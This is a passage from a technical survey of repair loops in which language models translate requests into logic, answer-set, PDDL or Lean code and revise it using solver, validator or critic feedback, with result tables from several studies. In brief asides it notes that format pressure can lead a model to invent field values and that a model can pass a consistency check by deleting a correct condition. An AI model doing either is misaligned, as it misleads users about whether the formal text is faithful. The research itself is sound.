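*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early loop of this kind, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to translate reasoning problems into logic for a solver. If the solver returned an execution error, the model tried again after receiving its faulty translation, the error message and some examples of how to correct common mistakes, such as a variable that no quantifier covers. The loop stopped when the solver reported no error or the model reached the limit on revisions. The model therefore never revised a translation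 that ran, even if it misstated the problem.

The table shows three of the five test sets. ProofWriter contains generated deduction problems, FOLIO contains problems that experts wrote in natural wording, and AR-LSAT contains questions from the American law school admission test.

| Model and problems | Ran, before repair | Ran, after repair | Correct among those that ran, before | Correct among those that ran, after |
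|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ProofWriter | 87.3% | 95.6% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| GPT-3.5, FOLIO | 66.7% | 84.3% | 61.8% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5, AR-LSAT | 11.3% | 21.8% | 57.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4, ProofWriter | 99.0% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4, FOLIO | 79.9% | 85.8% | 80.4% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4, AR-LSAT | 32.6% | 39.8% | 60.0% | 58.8% |

The last two columns cover only translations that ran, so they include more translations after repair than before. For GPT-4 on AR-LSAT, the percentages correspond to about 45 correct answers from 75 translations before repair and 54 from 92 afterwards. Nine of the 17 translations that ran only after repair gave the right answer, close to the rate for the others.

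The limit of this design is clearer on the other two test sets. On LogicalDeduction, a set of ordering puzzles, every translation by GPT-3.5 ran on the first attempt, but only 62.0% gave the right answer. On PrOntoQA, every translation by GPT-4 ran, and 83.2% gave the right answer. The loop had no error message to act on in either case, so it repaired nothing.

Even a successful repair could gain little, because when a translation would not run, Logic-LM had the model reason through the problem in ordinary language instead. On FOLIO, the published figures imply that GPT-4 answered about 30 of 41 such problems (73%) correctly this way. Repair made 12 of the 41 translations run, and about nine of those gave the right answer, which is nearly the same rate.

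Pan and colleagues also tried up to three rounds of repair on FOLIO. The share of translations the solver could run kept rising, but accuracy levelled off. They explain that error messages help turn invalid formulas into valid ones, but a valid formula can still misrepresent the problem. In one of their examples, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote that Dan ranks higher than Eve. The formula was valid, so the solver reported no error.

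Newer models make far fewer such errors on these tests. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) gave models one attempt to translate each problem, with no repair. GPT-5 correctly answered 98.7% of ProofWriter problems, 99.6% of LogicalDeduction problems and all PrOntoQA problems. Small models mostly failed to write valid logic, while mid-sized models' remaining errors were mainly errors of meaning.

Accuracy still falls on longer problems. With a solver, accuracy on generated problems that needed 14 to 17 steps of reasoning was 76.7% of the accuracy on problems of one or two steps. The study attributes this drop to translation errors, such as using predicates inconsistently, since the solver's reasoning stays sound at any length. The study did not include FOLIO or AR-LSAT, where Logic-LM had the most trouble. FOLIO remains difficult, at least for small models. Thatikonda and colleagues trained four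 models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to translate into logic, and none answered more than 41% of FOLIO's problems correctly.

### An answer-set loop that can revise programs that run

Ishay and Lee, whose six-house puzzle appeared above, built a loop that can also revise a program after it has produced an answer. The model writes an answer-set program from the request and a set of general instructions. The solver clingo runs the program for up to 80 seconds, and its output goes back to the model with the request and the program. The model then either rewrites the whole program, up to ten times, or approves the answer, which it is told to do only if it is absolutely sure.

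The tests contained 1,000 problems. Two problem sets were logic-grid puzzles like the one with the houses, and a third contained unusual variants of Sudoku. Mystery Blocksworld contained planning problems. The other problem sets tested default reasoning, in which a general rule holds unless an exception applies. In MultiLogicNMR, the model had to decide whether a conclusion holds in every answer set ("skeptical") or in at least one ("credulous"). BoardgameQA gives conflicting rules and states which takes priority.

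The figures below are averages across five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The first column shows their results when they answered directly, without a solver.

| Problems | Direct answer | Program, no revisions | Program, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic grids | 65.3% | 49.8% | 88.5% |
| Logic grids, up to 12 × 12 | 24.2% | 38.0% | 71.3% |
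| Sudoku variants | 8.4% | 31.6% | 59.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 64.2% | 44.0% | 72.6% |
| MultiLogicNMR, skeptical | 59.0% | 80.7% | 90.5% |
| MultiLogicNMR, credulous | 52.9% | 80.3% | 81.0% |
| BoardgameQA | 84.7% | 57.6% | 82.4% |
| Average | 51.3% | 54.6% | 78.0% |

Without revision, using a solver was hardly better on average than using none, and it was worse on three of the seven sets. Most of the benefit came when the model could revise. The gain varied by model, with o4-mini rising from 36.6% to 82.3% but DeepSeek-V3 only from 31.5% to 45.0%, despite averaging 5.4 revisions per problem. DeepSeek-V3 was the only one of the five models not trained in long reasoning. On the credulous questions, revision lowered three models' scores, including DeepSeek-V3's, which fell from 71.0% to 55.3%.

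Ishay and Lee call self-correction the main driver of performance. Their experiment shows that further attempts with clingo's output help a great deal, but it doesn't separate the effect of the output from that of the extra attempts. In the condition without revisions, the model wrote only one program, and no condition let it write several from scratch.

### Which errors the answer-set loop removed

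Ishay and Lee sorted the failures on the two logic-grid sets and the Sudoku variants by type. Their analysis leaves out DeepSeek-V3 and uses runs whose prompt included a long guide to clingo, whereas the averages above come from runs with a short one. The four models in the analysis produced 1,200 programs for 300 puzzles.

| Failure | No revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not compile | 360 | 18 |
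| Program runs out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Program has no solution | 116 | 104 |
| Program gives a wrong answer | 117 | 127 |
| Total | 610 | 258 |

Failures fell by 352, almost entirely because syntax errors fell by 342. The share of failures from programs that gave a wrong answer rose from 19% to 49%.

The loop may have repaired more faulty logic than these totals suggest. A program that doesn't compile may also contain logical errors, which appear only once the syntax is right. Ishay and Lee suggest that this is why wrong answers rose slightly. Of the 840 first programs that compiled, 250 (30%) failed in one of the other three ways. If the same share of the 360 programs with syntax errors had such faults too, repairing only the syntax would have left about 357 of these failures. The loop ended with 240, so on that assumption it removed about a third of them, compared with 95% of the syntax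 errors.

### A wrong answer and "unsatisfiable"

When a program has no solution, clingo reports little more than that fact. This shows that something is wrong, because a puzzle should have a solution, but any of dozens of rules could be responsible. When a program gives a wrong answer, the model can compare that answer with the request, as in the six-house puzzle. Ishay and Lee therefore expect wrong answers to be easier to correct, and they suggest adding unsatisfiable cores to the feedback, which Sarkar tested.

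Their counts only partly support this. A concrete answer helps the model find a fault, but the model must first detect that the answer is wrong. An "unsatisfiable" result clearly shows that the program needs work. The table below lists Gemini 2.5 Flash separately because its results differ sharply from those of the other three models.

| Guide in the prompt | Model | Wrong answers, before and after revision | Programs with no solution, before and after revision |
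|---|---|---|---|
| Long guide | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28, 34 | 36, 50 |
| Long guide | Other three | 89, 93 | 80, 54 |
| None | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50, 17 | 61, 164 |
| None | Other three | 77, 80 | 93, 67 |

Across the other three models, the number of programs with no solution fell by about 30% with or without a guide, while the total number of wrong answers hardly changed. Results varied by model. With the long guide, Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers fell from 39 to 18, while o4-mini's rose from 12 to 41. Overall, telling the models that a program was faulty seems to have mattered at least as much as showing them an answer.

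Gemini 2.5 Flash's results show the weakness of the bare message. Without a guide, the model began with 136 programs that did not compile and ended with none, but its programs with no solution rose from 61 to 164. On the larger logic grids, most of the faults in its final programs came from misusing clingo's operators, such as the one for absolute value, or "pooling", a shorthand for writing several facts at once. The misuse no longer caused a syntax error, so clingo reported only that there was no solution, and Flash often failed to find the cause in ten revisions. With the long guide, it ended with 50 programs that had no solution.

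### Missing constraints and the length of the prompt

The guides also affected how many conditions the models left out. The long guide summarizes clingo's manual in 22,000 tokens, and the short one covers only common features in 2,600 tokens. Ishay and Lee counted the faults that remained after revision in programs the same four models wrote for the larger logic grids.

| Fault | No guide | Long guide | Short guide |
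|---|---|---|---|
| Misused operator | 40 | 7 | 3 |
| Misused pooling | 44 | 33 | 13 |
| Missing constraint | 46 | 66 | 32 |
| Ran out of time | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 137 | 110 | 56 |

Both guides reduced mistakes in using the language, but missing constraints rose by 43% with the long guide and fell by 30% with the short one. Neither guide discusses the puzzles, so Ishay and Lee attribute the rise to the length of the prompt. With the long guide, a prompt that also included the puzzle, the program and clingo's output approached 30,000 tokens, and the models overlooked more of the clues.

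Prompt length explains the rise in missing constraints better than the possibility that the long guide exposed omissions that language errors had hidden. The short guide removed even more of the language errors, and missing constraints fell. However, most of the rise with the long guide came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from 14 missing constraints to 31. A repair loop also lengthens the prompt by adding old programs and solver output, so it may make omissions more likely too.

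Missing constraints were the most common remaining fault, making up 60% of the total with the long guide and 57% with the short one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, as it left out three constraints without a guide and none when given a guide.

### How often the model approved a wrong answer

Clingo's result ends this loop only if the model also approves the answer. Ishay and Lee checked the approved answers to all 1,000 problems, using the short guide.

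| Model | Approved | Approved but wrong | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 989 | 50 | 5.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 982 | 86 | 8.76% |
| o4-mini | 958 | 119 | 12.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 938 | 130 | 13.86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 667 | 249 | 37.33% |

The last column gives the share of approved answers that were wrong. The stronger models wrote better programs and made fewer mistakes in approving them. But when a strong model failed, it had usually approved a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved a wrong answer on 50 problems and withheld approval on only 11, so a user who trusted its approval would have missed most of its errors.

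### When the formal language does not suit the request

Ishay and Lee also tested their loop with an SMT solver instead of clingo, providing no guide for either solver. The SMT version scored higher on the larger logic grids (72.2% against 56.2%), probably because the models had seen more SMT code in training. On the skeptical questions, it scored 35.8%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, while the clingo version scored 92.9%.

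These questions require the assumption that anything without support is false. Answer-set programs make this assumption by default, but SMT solvers do not. Given a plain translation of the penguin rule, an SMT solver can't conclude that a bird flies when the formulas don't specify whether it is a penguin. The SMT version answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the skeptical questions, although this was correct for only about a third. Revision did not solve the problem, because the solver was working correctly on formulas that left out the default. Expressing the default would have required a more elaborate encoding than the models produced.

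### Planning problems that pass four checks and a critic

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, compared the formal texts themselves with references. Their loop starts with a correct PDDL file that defines the actions. The model has to write the second file, which describes one particular problem by its objects, initial facts and goal, and sometimes a quantity to minimize or maximize. The loop accepts the file only if it passes all of these tests:

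1. A parser can read it.
2. A program finds no undeclared objects, unknown predicates, wrong numbers of arguments or wrong types.
3. A planner finds a plan.
4. The plan validator VAL confirms that the plan works.
5. A language model, acting as critic, judges that the file matches the request.

If the file fails, the model receives the diagnostics and any criticism, and edits its draft. It has three attempts in total, but the loop stops early if the model returns the same file twice. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini as both writer and critic.

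After each run, Rosa and colleagues compared the file with a reference file that the loop never had access to. The two match if they have the same objects, initial facts, goal and quantity to optimize (if any), ignoring object names and the order of facts. For Blocksworld and two other domains, they also used a looser test of whether the two files describe equivalent problems.

The problems came from Planetarium, AutoPlanBench, and a set of older competition domains in PDDL 2.1, a version of the planning language that supports numbers and durations. Each setting had 60 problems, though a few runs timed out. Some prompts included one solved example from the same domain.

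| Problems | Accepted, first attempt | Accepted, final | Match reference, first attempt | Match reference, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 33.3% | 50.0% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Planetarium, with example | 51.7% | 58.3% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| AutoPlanBench, Blocksworld group | 64.9% | 77.2% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| The same, with example | 66.1% | 75.0% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| AutoPlanBench, logistics group | 40.0% | 41.7% | 66.7% | 56.7% |
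| The same, with example | 48.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% | 65.0% |
| PDDL 2.1 | 35.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| PDDL 2.1, with example | 56.7% | 73.3% | 3.4% | 6.7% |

Repair raised acceptance by 7 to 17 percentage points in six of the eight settings, but it never raised the share of files that matched the reference by more than about three points. In the Blocksworld group without an example, the loop accepted seven more problems after repair, but the number that matched did not change. Someone who measured only acceptance would therefore overestimate how much more faithful the files had become.

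In the logistics group without an example, the loop accepted one more problem after repair, but six fewer matched the reference. The critic may have caused some of this loss by rejecting correct files, because the model then has to edit them, and any edit that changes the content makes the file worse. At the end of these runs, the loop still rejected 11 files that matched the reference.

Rosa and colleagues give an example in which the critic rejected a correct file that matched the reference. In the request, crate 0 is on crate 2 and is clear. The critic reported a contradiction, but in this domain "clear" means only that nothing is on top of the crate.

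### The critic audit

To test the critic, Rosa and colleagues themselves checked 24 of the files for faithfulness to the request, regardless of whether each file matched the reference.

| Critic's judgement | Faithful, according to people | Unfaithful, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 9 | 3 |
| Reject | 8 | 4 |

The critic agreed with people in 13 cases, and a coin toss would agree in 12 on average. It rejected almost half of the faithful files, even though its prompt made acceptance the default when all the automatic checks passed. It also accepted three of the seven unfaithful files. The sample is too small for a precise error rate, but it gives no reason to treat this critic's acceptance as evidence of faithfulness.

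One of the false acceptances is a semantic omission. The request was for a rover to collect a soil sample and send back the data with as few recharges as possible. The file set the recharge counter to zero but lacked the instruction to minimize it. The file was readable, the planner found a plan, and the plan worked, so only the critic could have caught the omission.

### The same loop with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7

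The main results come from a small model. Rosa and colleagues repeated the experiments with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, using a slightly adapted prompt for the critic. These final results come from runs with no example in the prompt.

| Problems | GPT-5.5, accepted | GPT-5.5, match reference | Opus 4.7, accepted | Opus 4.7, match reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 100% | 81.4% | 100% | 76.7% |
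| AutoPlanBench, Blocksworld group | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 100% |
| AutoPlanBench, logistics group | 100% | 66.7% | 93.2% | 61.0% |
| PDDL 2.1 | 98.3% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 25.0% |

The stronger models passed nearly every check, mostly on the first attempt. Repair changed the match with the reference by at most 3.3 points in any of these settings, and slightly lowered it for GPT-5.5 on Planetarium.

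A mismatch is not always an error, however, because the same problem can often be written in several ways. Fewer than four in five of Opus's Planetarium files matched the reference, but all of them passed the looser test of equivalence, so none of the mismatches changed the problem. Differences in convention also explain much of GPT-5.5's low score in the logistics group. Adding one example from the same domain raised its match rate from 66.7% to 98.3%, though the example made much less difference to Opus.

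Other mismatches were more serious. All 59 of GPT-5.5's completed Planetarium files passed the checks and the critic, but four were not equivalent to the reference. Repair did not reduce that share. In the runs with stronger models, these four files are the most likely to be false acceptances.

The PDDL 2.1 results are the hardest to interpret. Every reference includes a quantity to optimize, and a file matches only if it contains the same expression. The equivalence test doesn't cover these domains, so it is unclear how many mismatches are harmless. Among the mismatches, Rosa and colleagues found both differences in encoding and real faults, including missing objectives and missing starting values. They did not repeat the critic audit for the stronger models, so the reliability of those critics is unknown.

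The requests were easier than most that a user would write, because a user would leave out more of the facts needed. For AutoPlanBench, a program used fixed templates to turn the reference files into English descriptions, so each description listed the facts that the file needed.

### What the loops have in common

All three loops were good at producing formal text that ran, but less reliable at preserving the meaning of the request. Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues (2025), in *From Legacy to Standard*, found a similar pattern outside logic and planning when they had models convert instructions for handling cyberattacks into a standard machine-readable format. After up to five rounds of error messages from a format checker, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made almost no syntax errors, but the converted instructions had lost a little of their meaning. Akbari Gurabi and colleagues warn that pressure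 to complete every field can lead a model to invent values for fields it should have left blank.

The loops differ in what can trigger a revision once the formal text runs. Logic-LM did not revise text that ran, and *Sage* describes the same weakness in Lean loops that stop as soon as a statement compiles. Ishay and Lee's loop had the model compare the answer with the request, which worked well for Gemini 2.5 Pro and badly for DeepSeek-V3. Rosa and colleagues added a separate critic, but with the small model it was wrong so often that it may have done harm.

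A solver can also prompt a revision by reporting a contradiction. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, calls such feedback rigorous but partial. The answer-set results partly fit that description. Across the three models other than Gemini 2.5 Flash, the total number of programs with no solution fell, but the total number of wrong answers did not, although results varied by model.

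The studies also measure different things, so their error rates aren't comparable. Pan and colleagues scored final answers, as did Ishay and Lee. A program that omits a clue can still give the right answer by luck, so the rate of wrong answers understates how often translations are unfaithful. Rosa and colleagues compared the translations with a reference. A strict comparison counts some faithful translations as failures, so it overstates how many are unfaithful.

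## What extra information exposes an omission?

The checker does not take the request as input, so a repair loop needs another source of information to detect a missing condition. Researchers have tried assumptions about the problem, examples of correct behaviour, known properties of the answer, and a second reading of the request by a model or a person.

### Assuming that the problem makes sense

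The easiest extra information to supply is the assumption that the request describes something possible. *VERUS-LM* (Callewaert, Vandevelde and Vennekens, 2025) presents a loop built on this assumption. The system translates the description of a domain separately from the question. For a car insurer, the description might contain the premium formula and the rule that applicants must be adults, and a question might be whether Ann is eligible.

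Once the translated description has no syntax errors, the solver IDP-Z3 tests whether all the formulas can be true together. If they can't, the system treats the contradiction as the model's mistake. The solver returns a minimal set of conflicting statements, and the model revises its translation. In the table, a translation is "usable" if it has no syntax errors and no contradiction.

| Problems | Usable, syntax repair only | Usable, with satisfiability check | Right among usable, syntax repair only | Right among usable, with satisfiability check |
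|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 88.2% | 98.2% | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| ProofWriter | 92.3% | 99.0% | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| FOLIO | 89.2% | 100% | 80.6% | 78.4% |
| LogicalDeduction | 93.7% | 99.3% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| AR-LSAT | 81.8% | 98.7% | 78.2% | 69.3% |

The check raised the number of right answers on all five test sets, but the quality of the repairs varied. The figures imply that nearly all the newly usable PrOntoQA translations gave the right answer, but only about a quarter of those for AR-LSAT did. Guessing among AR-LSAT's five options would be right a fifth of the time. Callewaert and colleagues explain that contradictions tend to arise when the description is hard to understand, which also makes them hard to correct.

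A consistency check is nearly useless against omissions, because leaving out a condition can't create a contradiction in classical logic. The model can pass the check by deleting a correct condition. The check also assumes that the request is consistent, which may be false, for example when the user asks for reasoning about fake news that contradicts itself. Callewaert and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't validate the formulas, and they are looking into having a domain expert do so.

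In planning, the corresponding assumption is that the goal can be reached. In *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a complete planning problem from a short goal such as "prepare a pizza". GPT-4 first described a plan in words and listed the actions the plan needed, then wrote the formal version. A program checked the result and returned each error with a suggested correction.

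Two of these checks can reveal an omission. One flags a goal fact that no action produces, and the other flags an initial fact that no action requires. Together they caught less than 2% of the errors found, while more than three-quarters of the errors involved wrong types or parameters.

The planner Fast Downward then looked for a plan. If it found none, an analysis searched for preconditions that the initial state lacked and no action could supply. If it found a plan, the analysis listed any actions that the plan didn't use. An unused action may indicate a missing dependency, because GPT-4 had listed the action as necessary, and Smirnov and colleagues observe that models tend to leave out dependencies between actions.

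In the earlier blocks problem, if the PDDL doesn't require a block to be clear before the hand picks it up, the planner can lift A with C still on top. Its plan never unstacks C or puts it down, so the analysis would report two unused actions. But if the PDDL instead omits the user's goal of having C on A at the end, the planner returns the four-step plan given earlier. That plan uses all four actions, so the analysis would find nothing wrong.

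Smirnov and colleagues ran their system five times on each of five domains. In the three simplest, every goal was reachable, but in the tyre-changing domain, four of the five goals were not. The plans for making pizza and delivering packages used only about half of the available actions. That doesn't necessarily mean half the dependencies were missing, since a delivery domain may contain aeroplanes that a local delivery doesn't need. They didn't measure how often an unused action pointed to a real fault, or return the results of this analysis to the model for repair.

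### Plans that should work

Examples provide more specific information. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (April 2026) tests two kinds of examples. Three models wrote PDDL for eight domains from English descriptions, and the researchers produced the examples from a correct version of each domain.

The first kind was a plan known to be valid. The plan validator VAL ran it in the model's version of the domain, and if the plan failed, the model received the step that failed or the goal that the plan missed. The second kind was a landmark, which here means a set of actions where every valid plan must include at least one of them. A planner solved practice problems in the model's domain, and if its plans contained none of these actions, the model received feedback that at least one was required.

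A valid plan may fail if the model's domain lacks an add effect but, as shown earlier, a missing precondition or delete effect alone won't make it fail. A landmark can expose either of these omissions, because a missing precondition often lets the planner skip a necessary step. In the blocks problem, every valid plan has to unstack C from A, but the plan that lifts A with C still on top skips that step.

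The researchers scored each domain on separate test problems by

The measure is the average of two shares, the share of plans from the correct domain that work in the model's domain and the share of plans from the model's domain that work in the correct one.

A domain whose only errors are missing preconditions gets full marks on the first half of this score and loses marks on the second. The table gives average scores, with the number of perfect scores out of 160 runs in parentheses. In these runs, the loop returned one randomly chosen message at a time, for at most 15 rounds.

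| Feedback | DeepSeek-chat | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% (13) | 46% (30) | 54% (17) |
| Valid plans | 47% (15) | 58% (44) | 64% (31) |
| Landmarks | 48% (22) | 61% (42) | 71% (35) |
| Both | 45% (11) | 61% (37) | 67% (32) |

Both kinds of example helped the two GPT-5 models, while DeepSeek-chat gained little. Landmarks gave the best average for GPT-5-mini, and combining the two kinds was no better than landmarks alone. At least 70% of the domains in every condition were still imperfect. The models without feedback had no chance to revise a finished domain, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

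In another version of the loop, the program tried several messages and continued from the most promising domain. The results were mixed. On one domain, GPT-5-mini's average with landmarks fell from 87% to 65%, possibly because the search judged domains partly by how many of the known valid plans failed in them. It stopped when none failed, which can happen even when a domain is missing preconditions.

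The results for a domain based on checkers fit this explanation. With search and both kinds of feedback, GPT-5-nano averaged 50% over 20 runs, with a standard error of zero. A domain would score exactly 50% if every valid plan worked in it but none of the plans it allowed were valid in the correct domain.

The main difficulty is obtaining the examples. The researchers generated them from a correct domain, but a user who needs a domain written wouldn't already have a correct one. Landmarks may be easier to supply by hand, because the user only has to know that a certain step is unavoidable and doesn't have to write a whole plan.

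### Plans that should fail

An invalid plan can expose a missing precondition directly, because the faulty domain lets it run further than it should. The domain-repair study by Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher included such plans, each with the step at which it must fail. In addition to the condition without test plans described earlier, the study tested the models with valid and invalid plans in their prompts. The results below are for the highest reasoning effort. A higher F1 means a closer match with the original domain.

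| Model | F1, without plans | F1, with plans | Tests passed, without plans | Tests passed, with plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 82% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.69 | 0.82 | 65% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.70 | 0.71 | 72% | 81% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 52% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.37 | 0.15 | 40% | 9% |

The plans helped DeepSeek V4 Pro considerably and made GPT-OSS-120B much worse. GLM 5.2 passed slightly more tests, but its repairs moved further from the original domain. Some prompts exceeded a model's context limit, and some answers were unreadable. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that reasoning about many long plans at once is too demanding, especially because the context window must also hold the model's own reasoning.

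Each model gave one answer, with no repair loop, and had to work out for itself what every plan would do, although a validator could have done that without error. The experiment therefore shows that adding examples to a prompt is unreliable, but not that tests run by a checker would be. The symbolic program's low F1 showed that tests alone are not enough either. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose having the model rank the plausible repairs while a symbolic program enforces the tests, but they have not built such a system.

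### Known properties of the answer

Sometimes the user knows something about the answer without knowing the answer, such as that a logic puzzle should have only one solution. A second solution then suggests that the formal text lacks a condition, as in the three-person puzzle. The program can look for a second solution by adding a constraint that rules out the first and running the solver once more. To find the missing condition, the model can then search the request for a clue that one solution satisfies and the other violates.

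The test can't detect an error that still leaves exactly one solution. It also doesn't apply to most plans and timetables, because they may have many correct answers.

When a theorem comes from a mathematics competition, the user knows that the claim is true and that proving it takes some work, and both facts can expose an omission. *Sage* gives examples from Compfiles, a community collection of competition problems formalised in Lean.

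One problem, from the 1972 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to prove that any ten different two-digit numbers contain two separate groups with the same sum. The Lean version didn't require the groups to contain any numbers. Two empty groups both add up to zero, so the theorem had a trivial proof.

A problem from 2017 asks for a polynomial that equals 1 at every point in a given set. The Lean version left out the polynomial's last term. For a set containing only the point (1, 0), all the remaining terms are zero, so the theorem implied that 0 equals 1. Lean can verify a proof that this version is false, and the omission became detectable because the original theorem was known to be true.

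### Comparing a revision with the earlier version

In the remaining methods, a person or a model compares the formal text with the request. *Logic-LM++* (Kirtania, Gupta and Radhakrishna, 2024) added such a comparison to Logic-LM, the early loop that revised a translation only when it wouldn't run. The new version's repair prompt includes the original problem. After each revision, a model judges whether the new translation fits the problem better than the old one. If it doesn't, the loop returns to the old translation.

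This prevents some of the errors that repair can introduce. In one example, the original sentence was "No young person teaches", and the first translation had a syntax error. The revision fixed the syntax but meant that all young people teach. The solver reported no error, but the revision failed the comparison, and a later attempt was correct.

With GPT-4, accuracy on FOLIO rose from 78.9% to 84.8%, about 12 more problems out of 204. Accuracy on ProofWriter didn't change. With GPT-3.5, accuracy on FOLIO fell slightly. The figures for the loop without the comparison match those published for Logic-LM, so the gain also includes any effect of the new repair prompt.

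Logic-LM++'s reported improvement over Logic-LM on AR-LSAT is doubtful. With GPT-4, the share of translations that ran and gave the right answer, out of all that ran, rose from 60.0% to 66.2%, but the 60.0% matches Logic-LM's result before any repair. After repair, more of Logic-LM's translations ran, and they gave about 54 right answers, compared with about 49 for Logic-LM++.

Comparing a revision with the earlier version can reveal that the revision lost a condition, but it can't reveal a condition missing from both. Kirtania and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their method does poorly when the first translation is far from correct.

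### Training a model to criticise its own translation

In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a Lean statement, check it against the original problem, and revise it until the model finds no more faults, all within a single response. The training rewarded both a faithful final statement and accurate criticism along the way.

The table compares this 8-billion-parameter model with one trained on the same data to write a single version. It gives the share of statements that compiled and that a separate model judged faithful.

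| Problems | Single version | With self-criticism |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, school competitions | 82.7% | 87.7% |
| ProofNet, undergraduate textbooks | 59.1% | 65.6% |
| PutnamBench, university competitions | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 16.7% | 46.7% |

The gain was larger on the harder competition problems. Part of the gain came from reinforcement learning, since a version trained without it scored 49.4% on PutnamBench.

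Human reviewers accepted 86.1% of the model's statements on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, close to the automatic scores. This supports the overall gain, although nearly a third of the ProofNet statements were still wrong.

### Combining a compiler with a semantic rater

*Sage* (September 2026) separates the effect of checking a statement against the original problem from the effect of compiling it. Its system first writes a Lean statement in four steps. In each round of repair, Lean checks the statement's form, and a language model called the rater compares the statement with the problem. The rater looks for missing, wrong or added conditions and proposes a corrected version. Lean compiles this version, and the repairing model receives it along with the result. The loop stops when the statement passes both checks, or after five rounds.

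The researchers ran the loop on 300 competition problems that came with worked solutions. Qwen3.6-27B both wrote and rated the statements. Gemma 4 31B served as an outside judge and had to approve a statement four times out of four.

| Repair | Compiles | Compiles and passes the outside judge | Compiles and passes the loop's rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 52.7% | 54.7% |
| Compiler only | 95.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% |
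| Compiler and rater | 96.0% | 77.3% | 93.7% |

Semantic feedback improved the result by 19 points according to the loop's own rater, but by 2.3 points according to the outside judge. That smaller gain amounts to seven problems and could be due to chance. The loop kept revising until its rater approved, so the rater's approval is weak evidence that the statements were better. At least 16% of all statements passed the rater but failed the outside judge.

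Compiler feedback alone produced most of the improvement because a statement has to compile before it can count as a success. Among statements that compiled, the share that passed the outside judge rose only slightly, from 77.5% without repair to 78.9% with compiler feedback and 80.5% with both kinds of feedback.

The rater helped more when the system had no worked solutions. The success rate, as scored by the outside judge, rose from 42.7% with compiler feedback alone to 50.3% with compiler and rater feedback. Average token use also rose, from 25,500 to 63,800 per problem.

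The outside judge may have rejected some faithful statements in this second test. If a problem asks for an unknown number, a faithful translation can state that such a number exists without giving its value. The judge's instructions, which came from an earlier project, include an example that marks down a translation for doing this. About 77% of the rejections of Sage's statements were classified as involving this preference against such translations.

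### How often a model misreads the formal text

A language-model rater reads the request, so it can in principle expose any omission. But it is neither deterministic nor sound, so adding it brings back the weakness that the checker was meant to remove. It may approve a statement on one reading and reject it on the next, or approve one that lacks a condition. Rosa and colleagues' small critic, for example, agreed with people on only 13 of 24 planning files.

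Larger tests give better estimates. Chen and colleagues built ConsistencyCheck, a set of 859 formal statements that experts labelled faithful or unfaithful. The Sage team tested its rater on this set and on ProofNetVerif. The error rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and label counts.

| Reader | Test set | Unfaithful statements accepted | Faithful statements rejected |
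|---|---|---|---|
| Sage's rater | ProofNetVerif | about 8% | 19% |
| Sage's rater | ConsistencyCheck | about 24% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | ConsistencyCheck | about 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ConsistencyCheck | about 35% | 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall accuracy of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, at 85.8%, but it still accepted about a third of the unfaithful statements because it approved most of the statements it was given. In a repair loop, false acceptance matters more than overall accuracy because it ends the loop with a wrong formal text.

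Repeated attempts make this worse because each one gives a wrong text another chance to pass, which can't happen with a sound checker. Suppose every version the model writes is unfaithful and the rater accepts each independently with probability α. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, the chance that the rater accepts at least one of five versions is about 75% for α = 0.24 and about 34% for α = 0.08.

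Real rounds aren't independent, and a good criticism may lead the model to restore the missing condition before the rater makes a mistake. Requiring several approvals, as Sage's outside judge does, reduces errors that vary from one reading to the next but helps less with errors the model makes every time.

### Translation back into ordinary language

Another way to compare the two texts is to translate the formal one back into English. If the translator doesn't have the original request, it can't fill in what the formal text lacks. For the puzzle without its last clue, the back-translation would be "Ann comes before Ben, and Cal is not first". A user who can't read logic could notice that the rule against Cal being last is missing.

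*Sage* criticises this method as used in LoC-Decomp (Shi et al., 2026), which cuts a Lean statement into parts, translates each into ordinary language, and has a model compare the result with the request. The translation can hide an error. In Lean, dividing the natural number 1 by 2 gives 0, because natural-number division discards the remainder, but a translator may render the expression as "half of". Translating the parts separately can also lose the connection between a variable and the condition that governs it. The comparison may reject a correct statement if its translation is worded differently from the request. *Sage* describes these risks without measuring how often they occur.

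### Human correction

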